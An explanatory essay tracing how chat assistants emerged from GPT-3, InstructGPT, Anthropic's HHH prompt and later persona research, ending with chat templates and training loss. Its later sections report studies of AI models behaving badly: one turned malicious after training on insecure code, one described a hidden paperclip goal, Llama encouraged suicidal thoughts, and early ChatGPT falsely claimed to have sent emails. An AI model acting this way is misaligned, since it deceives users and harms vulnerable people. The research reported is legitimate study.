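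The test also left out how skilled users worked with GPT-3. They rewrote their prompts and threw away most of the results. Gwern Branwen, for example, kept only about one in five of GPT-3's poems. The contractors' judgements measure which model gives the better typical answer, but not which gives the best answer out of ten. The prompts all came from the Playground, where people experiment, rather than from finished products whose developers might have spent weeks refining a prompt for one task. For much of the project, OpenAI was also choosing its customers from a waiting list that had started with its employees' contacts.

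*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a paper from outside the project, includes a small test in which models had to remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the largest InstructGPT 35.6%, each with a standard error of 1.3 points. The gap is too small to show that GPT-3 was better, but InstructGPT had no clear advantage even though the task was to follow an instruction.

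InstructGPT was much better than text completion for someone who typed a request and took the first answer, as most people did. The case for it was weaker, or the researchers hadn't tested it, for translation, some reading tasks and work that depended on picking the best of many attempts.

### A new default in the same text box

On 27 January 2022, after more than a year of beta testing, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API. The completion endpoint and the Playground did not change, so following instructions did not require a chat window. Users could now write "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old" and expect an explanation, and they could still paste in a transcript with Marv for the model to continue.

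The models that customers received differed from those in the paper. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI said it had trained the customer models on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different" method. It later listed text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, two of the main instruction models of 2022, as trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that contractors had rated 7, the top score. Text-davinci-003 was the first of its large general-purpose text models that it listed as trained with PPO. The two earlier models followed instructions well enough to sell without the reinforcement learning step, though many people at the time assumed they had been trained with RLHF.

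Ten months after making InstructGPT its default model, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which MIT Technology Review (2022) described as a sister model. OpenAI had again begun by asking people to write examples of good responses, but this time the prompts were dialogues.

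## Why a fixed assistant character was easier to train

OpenAI moved from document completion to dialogue partly because labelers, the people who write and rank training answers, could more easily tell what a good reply looked like in a chat. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, explained this to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024). He said the task for the earlier instruction models was to "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way". He thought this task was poorly defined and said it confused both the labelers and the model. With chat, he said, people already had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave.

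### One line of a story

Suppose a customer's prompt is the single sentence "The lighthouse keeper had not spoken to anyone since March." One labeler reads it as the opening of a ghost story and adds a bleak second sentence in the same voice. Another follows the task's requirement to be nice and has a friend row out to the lighthouse with a cake. The labelers can't tell from the prompt who wrote it or why, so you couldn't call either answer wrong.

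Disagreements like this weaken the training. If half the labelers prefer the ghost story and half prefer the cake, the reward model gets the lowest loss by giving both the same score, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards neither. If nine labelers in ten prefer the ghost story, the reward model gets the lowest loss by scoring it 2.2 points higher, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model strongly towards it.

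In a chat, the customer might write: "This is the first line of my ghost story. Please write the next paragraph." The labeler then knows that an assistant is helping someone with a story. If the customer sends only the sentence about the lighthouse keeper, the assistant can ask what they want done with it. A text completion can't easily do that, because a story rarely continues with a question to its author. Labelers may still disagree about which paragraph is better, because their tastes differ.

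OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT had already told contractors to settle hard cases by imagining which answer they would want from a customer assistant. A dialogue includes that assistant as a speaker in the text, so the model can use the idea too.

A fixed character may also help the model apply what it learns from one conversation to others. InstructGPT had to play Marv the sarcastic chatbot in one prompt and a friendly helper in the next, so learning to answer well in one role was little help in the other. Schulman recalled that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email, because the model was playing an obliging assistant. His team added roughly 30 examples in which the assistant explained that it couldn't do such things, and the model applied the lesson to many abilities the examples hadn't mentioned. He also said that a model trained as an assistant only in English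 usually behaves well in Spanish, because it has learned the helpful persona from the English replies.

Schulman gave no figures for how often labelers agreed on chats and on completions, and he wasn't sure of the exact number of examples. His explanation fits how the training works, and he was in a good position to know, but it's one participant's account of why his own project succeeded.

### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

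Schulman had earlier worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI project in which a language model answered questions by browsing the web. People often want to ask a follow-up question, and sometimes their first question is ambiguous and the model ought to ask what they mean. Schulman said it was clear after the first version that the next one should be conversational.

His team developed the chat assistant from GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022. They soon found that it was good at helping with code. It could also browse the web, but they later emphasized this less because the model already knew so much. Friends and family tried the assistant for a while as the team considered a public release.

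OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning effort at the time went into instruction models rather than chat, because customers used the instruction models. When GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, OpenAI's researchers gave it the same instruction training, and the results drew attention away from chat for a while. The new models could write excellent answers, but they also made things up and sometimes produced what Schulman called "pretty unhinged outputs". The researchers eventually combined the instruction data with the chat data to get the advantages of both. Schulman thought the chat models were clearly easier to use and handled their own limitations more sensibly.

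Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released another instruction model trained with reinforcement learning, presumably text-davinci-003. Schulman told Patel that anyone who put a chat interface around that model would have got "decently close" to ChatGPT. The earlier model was good at writing and poetry, but less accurate than ChatGPT about facts and its own limits. If he is right, instruction training had already supplied most of ChatGPT's abilities, and the chat data mainly made it more reliable. His comparison is informal, and the two models may have differed in other ways.

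Patel also asked whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which let customers train models on their own examples. Schulman thought an outsider could have come fairly close if the service had offered GPT-3.5, but not with a single round of training on answers written by people. A model has trouble imitating even excellent human answers perfectly, because they may contain things it can't produce. An outsider who didn't use reinforcement learning would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers. A clear idea of the character made labeling easier, but people still had a lot of it to do.

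Google had published work on chat systems before ChatGPT, first Meena and later LaMDA. Schulman described them as more like base models that specialized in chat. Judging by the examples in Google's papers, he thought they were mainly for fun, with the model pretending to be some persona. They didn't seem able to help him reorganize his code. This is a competitor's impression from published examples, so it doesn't establish what Google's models could have done with different training. But a model can be very good at conversation without having one fixed character or being much help with work.

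### Anthropic's fourteen conversations

Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had a different reason for developing an assistant. Its researchers wanted a general test case for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human preferences and values. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) proposed an assistant that people could ask for help with any task involving text. The goal was for it to be helpful, honest and harmless (HHH).

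"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" briefly explains what it means by helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for any details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure, and doesn't misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. These aims can conflict, for instance when a user asks for help with something that would hurt other people.

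The first version of this assistant needed no further training. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, between a human and an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. They placed these conversations before the user's message, and the base model predicted the assistant's next reply. The model marked the end of the reply by writing "Human:", the label for the other speaker. OpenAI's customers had used the same method in 2020, with shorter transcripts.

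The researchers wrote the conversations before they had any tests to optimize them for. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the models often avoided harmful behavior. The base model had presumably learned from its training text how polite, responsible people respond to such requests. The 14 examples affected the models' behavior in situations that no example covered, which supports the idea that a character is an efficient way to specify behavior.

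Askell and colleagues tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse response, and checked which one the model favored. The prompt improved the scores, and larger models tended to do better with it. The models scored highest on honesty, which the researchers found "a bit ironic" because the same models made things up in conversation.

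They also measured toxicity by having models continue 1,000 pieces of text, half of them already toxic. Without the prompt, larger models produced more toxic continuations. The prompt reduced toxicity, and on the toxic half it helped the larger models more. An automatic detector scored the continuations, and the researchers warned that such detectors have known problems.

On programming tests, which used models with extra training on Python code, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of general language prediction, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of all sizes.

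### Training the prompt into the model

The 4,600-word prompt filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens these models could handle at once, and it could waste computing power and memory whenever the model wrote a reply. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there.

Training the model on the 14 conversations has a different effect from putting them in its prompt. Training makes the model assign a higher probability to similar text, while a prompt makes it continue as though the conversations had just taken place. For example, if a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the model will predict 64 next with near certainty. Training on that list instead won't make it predict 64 at the start of a new text, though it will quickly pick up the pattern if the text begins counting. Training on so few examples may also damage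 the model's other abilities.

Context distillation uses two copies of the base model. The researchers take a passage from a large collection of text, such as the original training data, and give it to the first copy with the 14 conversations in front. They give the same passage to the other copy without the conversations. Both copies estimate the probability of each possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the copy without the prompt to bring its estimates closer. The loss is

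L(θ) = D(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where C is the prompt, X is the passage, p₀ is the original model, and p_θ is the model in training, with parameters θ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. To calculate it, you take each possible outcome, multiply its probability under the original model by the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and add up the results. It is zero when the two models agree.

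As a hypothetical example, imagine that a passage ends with a question and that there are only two ways to continue:

| Continuation | Original model, with the prompt | New model before training | New model after some training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An answer | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Another question | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| Loss | – | 0.53 | 0.03 |

The new model learns to predict an answer without being given the conversations. It is trained to match the original model's probabilities, so nobody has to write more answers.

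Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many tests, including toxicity. It slightly improved the largest models' scores on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions that OpenAI also used. Contractors who chatted with both versions preferred the full prompt about 53% of the time, which the researchers considered weak evidence that distillation had lost something. A prompt with only one example conversation also seemed to do worse than one with the full set.

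These preferences aren't very precise. The contractors came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and had simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly. They hardly noticed any difference between the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, though the researchers didn't believe the two were equally capable. The comparison also left out models with no prompt, because those were very unlikely to keep to a dialogue format.

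Askell and colleagues expected prompts to have serious limits. A model that imitates an honest-sounding assistant may still imply that it can book a flight when it can't, because that's what its training text would lead it to predict. Schulman's team had a model that implied it could send emails, and they needed training examples about what it could do.

### Could a prompt replace the training?

If 14 conversations can produce a usable assistant, companies may not need so many labelers. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) supports this view. Its method, URIAL, puts a system prompt (general instructions that come before the conversation) and as few as three worked examples before every request. The examples are the same for every request and mainly demonstrate the style of a good answer. The paper reports that Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b, two strong open base models of the time, did better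 with URIAL than with supervised fine-tuning, or with fine-tuning followed by RLHF. It takes this as evidence that the effects of such training are largely superficial.

Researchers disagree about whether a few examples are enough. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) examines the question. URIAL beat the trained versions of two models, but this doesn't prove that training adds nothing, because those versions may have had mediocre training. In OpenAI's 2022 test, contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt that won the researchers' contest. That test doesn't refute URIAL, because GPT-3 was an older model and only one prompt was used.

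A strong base model probably contains most of what it needs to play an assistant, and a short prompt can bring out much of it. Training is still useful for things the base model can't guess, such as whether a particular assistant can send email.

### An unfinished character

Everyone may have an idea of a helpful robot, though not a very detailed one. In the essay *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) objected that developers had left the assistant badly underspecified and the model had to invent the rest. In the discussion under the essay, nostalgebraist added that people chose some of the assistant's qualities early on, perhaps without much thought.

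The words "helpful, honest and harmless" describe how the assistant should treat people, but not what it cares about or why it answers questions. A base model continuing a dialogue with a nurse can draw on a great deal of writing by and about nurses, but in 2021 there was hardly any real writing by general-purpose AI assistants. According to nostalgebraist, telling the assistant that it is a program that predicts text doesn't help much, because that description refers back to the model's own predictions and leaves the character as vague as before.

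This complicates Schulman's argument. Labelers can be consistent about a request to fix code because they all know what a helpful reply looks like, but they have much less guidance when a user asks the assistant whether it minds being switched off. A reply to nostalgebraist pointed out that many different characters could give acceptable answers throughout training, including characters that would behave badly later.

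nostalgebraist wanted developers to write a full character deliberately, with helpfulness as one of its many traits. One reader answered that Anthropic had already started to do this with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. Another defended the short list. Companies feel entitled to rule out obviously bad behavior, this reader argued, but are much less sure that they have the right to decide what else a new kind of person should be like. That is a fair reason for caution, though leaving a trait out doesn't mean the assistant won't have it.

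### Selecting a persona

Anthropic's researchers have since looked for evidence of where the missing traits come from. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them. The paper doesn't claim the idea is original, as several writers had discussed it before. On this view, training the assistant to give a particular answer to a question would make it more like the sort of person who would answer that way.

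The method explains why a model that researchers trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests also began to express a desire to harm people. A person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious character more probable. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the model didn't become malicious in this way, because writing it was a sign of following instructions.

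Assistants also give answers that seem to come from human characters or from fiction. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude, Anthropic's assistant, referred to "our ancestors". One Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers started Claude's private reasoning with a remark about concealing its secret goal, and the model went on to describe the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI taking over the world. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that Anthropic's training rewarded that goal. It seems much more likely that the model filled in the missing goal from a familiar story.

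What people write about assistants can therefore affect how assistants behave. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Another team found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the original training text led to a better-behaved assistant, and that descriptions of badly behaved AI had the opposite effect. Both teams deliberately added such writing, so their results don't show how much ordinary public discussion matters. One of the first people to reply to nostalgebraist's essay agreed with nearly all of it but doubted that talking about future alignment problems had a substantial effect.

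Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior its character explains. Some mistakes don't look human, such as when Claude denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and then immediately corrected itself. They attribute these mistakes to the model simulating the character badly. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any strange behavior could be explained as bad simulation. They also warn that researchers may find it easier to interpret the parts of a model that survive from its original training, which would make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is.

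### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the assistant character inside three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, under five different instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. For each role, they averaged the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They did the same for answers the model gave in its usual assistant character.

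They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts towards one end and professionals such as consultants and reviewers towards the other. The default assistant was very close to the professional end, and somewhere in the middle on the other main directions. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the difference between the average activations of the default assistant and those of all the other roles.

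They could change how firmly the model stayed in character by adding or subtracting this difference as it wrote. When they told Qwen it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed it away from the assistant character, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

In the experiment most relevant to the history of the assistant, the researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and applied it to the base versions, which had no assistant training. They had these base models continue openings such as "My job is to". Pushing the models towards the assistant produced more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. So these chat models seem to have inherited much of the assistant from helpful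 people in the original training text, and learned only later that it was an AI. This helps explain why so few examples can bring out an assistant. It also partly answers nostalgebraist's objection, because the character started with more than three words.

However, training didn't fix the models firmly in that character. The researchers had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The chat models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with coding or writing, but drifted away from it when the simulated user discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI. In one conversation with a user in distress, Llama ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

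The user's latest message predicted how closely the next reply would match the assistant character, accounting for 53% to 77% of the variation. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models in character, but requests to write in a particular voice, such as making a text rougher and more ironic, moved them away from it.

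## Why users took to the chat window

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, traces ChatGPT back to customers talking to GPT-3 in the Playground. In Sequoia's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, an interview at the venture capital firm's 2025 conference, he recalled that OpenAI had released GPT-3 through an API because it couldn't think of a product to build and hoped somebody else would. Few people did, and the only real businesses he could remember from that period sold copywriting. But people loved talking to the model, even though it was "terrible at chat". By the time of GPT-3.5, he said, perhaps eight kinds of business were possible, and OpenAI had become much more convinced that people just wanted to talk to the model.

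Altman was speaking more than two years after ChatGPT succeeded, as the head of the company that sells it, and some earlier evidence doesn't fit his story very well. When OpenAI's contractors sorted the Playground prompts for InstructGPT, they counted only 8.4% as chat, though people who typed some of the questions and brainstorming prompts may also have felt they were talking to the model. In *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admits that he didn't know whether releasing the chatbot would work. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the hype. Customers may well have enjoyed talking to GPT-3, but OpenAI was probably less sure what to do about it than Altman's later account suggests.

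### One task in three messages

Suppose a tenant wants to email the landlord about a broken boiler. With plain GPT-3, the tenant first has to write the start of a document that would contain such an email. This opening might describe a polite but determined tenant, give an example of a similar email, and end with "Subject:". The tenant also has to choose a stop sequence, or the model may go on to write the landlord's reply. If the email sounds too timid, the tenant deletes it, changes the description and tries again.

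In ChatGPT, a tenant can type "Write to my landlord. The boiler stopped working on Monday." The model writes an email and stops. If the email is too timid, the tenant can reply "Make it firmer and mention that we have a baby" without explaining the situation again, and then "Now make it short enough to text." The shorter version should still mention Monday and the baby, because the program sends the model the earlier messages along with the latest one.

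Follow-up messages can be too short to understand on their own. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) give a made-up example in which someone asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers and then writes "10 more". When they classified messages from ChatGPT's users, they gave their classifier up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation so that it could interpret messages like this.

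A conversation also lets people work out what they want as they go. The tenant may not realize the email should be firmer until after reading a draft. Someone writing a few-shot prompt has to decide what a good answer looks like before seeing one.

These conveniences came from different changes:

| With plain GPT-3 | With ChatGPT | Main reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user writes examples to show what the task is | The user states the task | Instruction training |
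| The user chooses a stop sequence | The model ends its own reply | Training on complete answers |
| The user edits the prompt and runs it again | The user asks for a correction | Training on dialogue and the chat window |
| The user manages all the text in one box | The program keeps the messages in order | The chat window |

InstructGPT's users already had the first two of these improvements. They could even type a correction below the model's answer in the Playground and submit the text again. The chat window mostly made this tidier for them, but it also made it obvious to people who had never used a language model that they could reply.

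### Talking to a model like a person

Before ChatGPT came out, researchers had begun to study how people without AI expertise wrote prompts. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked ten non-experts to improve a chatbot that guided users through a recipe. The researchers built a tool that let participants write instructions for the chatbot, talk to it, and check whether a change helped in other conversations.

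The participants tried ideas as they thought of them and did little systematic testing. They tended to generalize from a single result, so they might stop working on a problem after one good conversation, or give up on an instruction after it failed once. They also preferred telling the chatbot what to do over giving it examples, and expected it to understand instructions as a person would. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues considered these expectations a barrier to writing good prompts.

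The same habits cause less trouble in a chat window. The participants were designing a chatbot that had to behave well in other people's conversations, which they would never see. Our tenant needs only one good email and can read it before sending. If the first instruction doesn't work, a second one often will. Ten participants are enough to reveal some common kinds of mistake, but too few to estimate how often people make them.

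People also struggled when they used an assistant for themselves. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 16 people tried to get help with software from assistants based on language models. One participant assumed the assistant worked like a search engine. Another typed keywords from the task and needed several rounds of clarification. Only two participants got the output they wanted from an assistant called SoftAIBot, and both had broken the task into steps in their prompts.

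Participants said the guidelines for writing prompts were unnecessary because trying again was faster. The researchers compared this to the "active user paradox", people's tendency to start a task even when learning the tool first would save them time. One participant liked being able to type anything and then check whether the answer was what they needed. But another spent a long time looking for the right menu and couldn't tell whether the prompt was at fault.

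*How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of research on prompting, says that writing effective prompts can still challenge experienced users, but that refining a request over several rounds can improve the answer considerably. Chat therefore makes a poor prompt easier to fix, as long as the user can tell that something is wrong with the answer.

### The release of ChatGPT

According to Kahn, the team that built ChatGPT thought a chatbot would suit reinforcement learning because conversations with people would provide constant feedback. OpenAI gave an early version to beta testers, who were less enthusiastic than it had hoped. Brockman said the testers were unsure what they were supposed to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right training data.

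Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said another problem with specialized products was that whenever OpenAI tested one, people wanted to use it for all sorts of other things, according to Lenny Distilled, a site that collects quotations from Lenny Rachitsky's podcast. After these tests, OpenAI went back to the general chatbot.

Rachitsky writes in *Inside ChatGPT* that OpenAI launched ChatGPT, originally named "Chat with GPT-3.5", ten days after deciding to release it. He counts the lack of a waiting list among the accidental decisions that shaped its history. OpenAI had made people apply for access to GPT-3, but anyone could sign up for ChatGPT and start typing.

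OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Within a day, people had used it to debug code, write a recipe for chocolate-chip cookies and script an episode of *Seinfeld*. More than a million people tried it in the first five days. Chatterji and colleagues counted more than 100 million weekly users after one year and almost 350 million after two, though someone with two accounts could be counted twice. According to *ChatGPT's Next Act* (2026), a summary of a later interview with Turley, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by March 2026, and the original plan was for a demo that would shut down after a month.

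### How much difference did the window make?

OpenAI had released text-davinci-003 through its API only days before ChatGPT. Both could follow instructions, and OpenAI had trained both with reinforcement learning, but people used them in very different circumstances:

| | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main form of training | Instructions | Instructions and dialogue |
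| Where people used it | The Playground or a developer's program | A chat window |
| Price | By the token, after a trial credit | Free |
| Intended users | Mainly developers | The general public |

John Schulman told Patel that a chat wrapper on the earlier instruction model would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. He was comparing what the two products could do, so his remark isn't evidence of how many people would have used each. Dialogue training may still have helped keep users, since ChatGPT was better at recognizing its limitations.

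The comparison can't separate the effects of the chat window, the price and the easier access. To separate them, OpenAI would have needed to offer the same model to similar groups in a free Playground, a free chat window and a paid chat window. It released one combination to the public, and by then publicity was also bringing people in.

The beta test is some evidence that a chat window wasn't enough by itself, because testers had a chatbot to talk to and still didn't know what to do with it. After the public release, people could see what others were using it for, which may have partly solved this problem. Altman also remembers that people enjoyed talking to GPT-3 in the Playground without a chat window, which suggests that the window doesn't fully explain the appeal.

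The service was also free, which probably mattered. Altman said at the time that each interaction cost OpenAI "single-digit cents" in computing. According to Lenny Distilled, Turley said OpenAI originally introduced the paid subscription to reduce demand, so the company evidently expected a charge to put people off.

The chat window explains even less of the later growth in use. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up and found that messages per active user rose over time in every group. They attributed this to better models and to users slowly finding new uses for them. This measure leaves out people who had stopped using ChatGPT, and those who remained may not be typical. But total messages from the earliest group, which don't have that problem, fell somewhat during 2023, began rising again in late 2024 and reached their highest level in 2025. Rachitsky similarly reports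 that some users leave and return months later to use ChatGPT more. Over this period, the basic exchange of messages stayed much the same, while the models improved and OpenAI added features such as web search and image generation.

Users most likely took to the chat window because instruction training made the models useful to people who didn't know how to write a prompt, and because the window was free, which let a huge number of those people try them.

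### The trouble with an empty box

The beta testers' confusion illustrates a common objection to chat, that an empty text box doesn't show people what the system can do. People can learn from a photo editor's menus that it can crop a picture, but with a chatbot they have to think of a request and try it.

*Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*, an essay by one of the creators of Copilot for Docs, proposes putting more of this information into the interface. Copilot for Docs is an assistant for software documentation, and its users need different answers depending on how experienced they are and whether they are in a hurry. The team experimented with sliders so that users wouldn't have to explain this in every question.

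The essay also objects to the way people refine an answer in chat. Language is good for "rough direction" but can be clumsy for final adjustments. The essay's example is a request to improve a paragraph from *Walden*. To change one word in a chat, you may have to describe the change, wait for a new paragraph and check that everything else is still the same, which becomes tedious with a long report. In an ordinary editor you can change the word yourself, and Playground users could edit the model's text in the same way.

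An opinion article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, goes further, calling for prompting to be phased out as soon as possible. It argues that prompting shouldn't be confused with real conversation, in which people work together to understand each other. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody needs to learn how to use a chatbot because everybody knows how to talk. The participants in "Why Johnny Can't Prompt" were misled by what they knew about instructing people.

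Turley also sees the chat window as an unfinished design. Lenny Distilled quotes him saying that chat was "the simplest way to ship at the time" and that he was baffled by its success, and even more by how many companies copied it. In *Nick Turley*, an unofficial transcript of the interview, he compares ChatGPT to MS-DOS, Microsoft's old operating system controlled by typed commands, and says OpenAI hasn't built Windows yet. According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of his views, he expects people to keep using natural language but doubts that taking turns is the best long-term format for it. He has future products to promote, but he is also criticizing the design of a product he runs.

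### What people use it for

People have found uses for the empty chat box despite its faults. Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025 and had AI models classify them, so that no researcher read the messages. They classed 49% as "asking", where the user wants information or advice, and 40% as "doing", where the user wants ChatGPT to produce something. The other 11% were "expressing", where the user wants neither. Practical guidance, information and writing together made up about 77% of conversations.

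Around two-thirds of the writing conversations involved changing text that the user had provided, such as editing, summarizing or translating it. This includes the kind of work that looks awkward in the *Walden* example, so the inconvenience clearly doesn't put everyone off. But the data covers only people who chose to use ChatGPT, and it doesn't show whether they would have done better with another interface. Most of the researchers also worked for OpenAI.

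One trend fits the critics' argument. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later, although the number of technical requests roughly doubled because total messages grew more than fivefold. Chatterji and colleagues suggest the share may have fallen because programming was growing very quickly outside ChatGPT, in code editors and autonomous agents. For longer programming work, many developers seem to have preferred tools that could work directly on their files.

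"Asking" also grew faster than "doing", and users were more satisfied with the answers. A question and a short reply fit easily into a chat, though people may be easier to please with advice than with a finished document.

A newer study with the same title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), applied the same three categories to conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. "Asking" was the most common in all four countries throughout the period. Conversations about work were more likely to involve "doing", as in OpenAI's data, where "doing" accounted for about 56% of work-related messages. Chat is awkward for producing and revising long documents, and this is therefore likely to matter more at work than in private use.

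## How a chat is turned into text for the model

Each time someone sends a message in a chat window, a program uses a fixed pattern, called a chat template, to turn the conversation so far into one long text. The model then continues that text token by token, as GPT-3 did. In March 2023, OpenAI let outside developers use ChatGPT's model by sending a list of messages instead of a prompt. OpenAI explained in its announcement, which Keshwani quotes in notes on chat formats, that the input was "still rendered to the model as a sequence of" tokens.

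### One conversation in two formats

Suppose a developer tells the assistant to answer in one short sentence. A user asks for the capital of California, the assistant replies that it is Sacramento, and the user asks how many people live there. The developer's program stores this as a list of four messages. Each message has content and a role, which labels whose words they are. The developer's instruction has the role "system", both questions have the role "user", and the answer has the role "assistant".

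OpenAI's template at the time was Chat Markup Language, or ChatML, and the GitHub user edwardzjl (2023), in *openai's chat markup language*, preserved a copy of OpenAI's description. ChatML has one marker that opens a message and another that closes it. Anthropic used plain labels for Claude, and Anthropic's guide for developers who were leaving that format shows how its pieces correspond to a list of messages. The two templates would write our conversation like this, from top to bottom:

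| Part of the conversation | ChatML | Anthropic's text format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's instructions | Opening marker, "system", line break, the instructions, closing marker | The instructions, with no label |
| Each question | Opening marker, "user", line break, the question, closing marker | Two line breaks, "Human:", the question |
| The earlier answer | Opening marker, "assistant", line break, the answer, closing marker | Two line breaks, "Assistant:", the answer |
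| The cue for a new answer | Opening marker, "assistant", line break | Two line breaks, "Assistant:" |

The text ends right after the cue, and the model continues it with the assistant's answer about Sacramento's population. In ChatML, the model then writes the closing marker. The software stops the model there, removes the marker and returns the answer as a new message. OpenAI's (2024) document on model behavior describes the same division of work, in which the application sets the role and the model generates the content and the end of the turn.

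For a while, Microsoft's customers could convert a chat into text themselves. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* explains how to write a conversation as a single ChatML string and send it to a completion endpoint, with the closing marker as the stop sequence. This worked with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of OpenAI's first chat models, so customers could use a chat model through the same kind of endpoint as GPT-3.

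The guide also shows the numbers that the model receives. If the whole conversation is a user saying "Hello", the text becomes seven tokens:

| Token number | What it stands for |
| --- | --- |
| 100264 | Marker that opens a message |
| 882 | user |
| 198 | Line break |
| 9906 | Hello |
| 100265 | Marker that closes a message |
| 100264 | Marker that opens a message |
| 78191 | assistant |

Anthropic's completion endpoint also accepted raw text, but Anthropic required the text to be a conversation that began with the human's turn and ended with the assistant's. The prompt "Hello, world" produced an error, and so did a prompt with one line break before "Assistant:" instead of two. The endpoint corrected smaller mistakes, such as a space after the final label, without returning an error. (The model normally writes that space itself, as in the sample reply in Anthropic's guide.) Developers could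 write the first words of Claude's reply after the last label, but they couldn't submit half a short story without labels and have Claude continue it.

### Training the model to write one part

A template only works well if the model has learned what follows the cue. Developers teach it this with example conversations in the same format, and they usually count only the assistant's words when they calculate the loss. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which introduced a family of open chat models called Tülu, gives a formula that we can write as

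L(θ) = −Σⱼ mⱼ log p_θ(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

where tⱼ is the token at position j, p_θ is the probability from a model with parameters θ, and mⱼ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's turns and 0 for all others. Without mⱼ, this would be the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The model still reads the user's messages, because they are among the earlier tokens that it bases its predictions on. It just isn't penalized for failing to predict them.

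Before training, the model might give "Sacramento", the first answer in our conversation, a probability of 50%, assuming the word is a single token. It might then give the closing marker only 10%, since many texts would continue with more about the city. The loss is 0.69 for the word and 2.30 for the marker, so most of what the model learns from this example is to stop after the answer.

When developers train a model on a long conversation, they have to decide which of the assistant's answers it should learn to produce. According to RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, some train on every assistant turn, while others train only on the last one and treat everything before it as context. The book also has an exercise in which readers train a base model with 1 billion parameters on example conversations. At first, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers. After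 a few hundred training steps, it gives concise answers and then stops.

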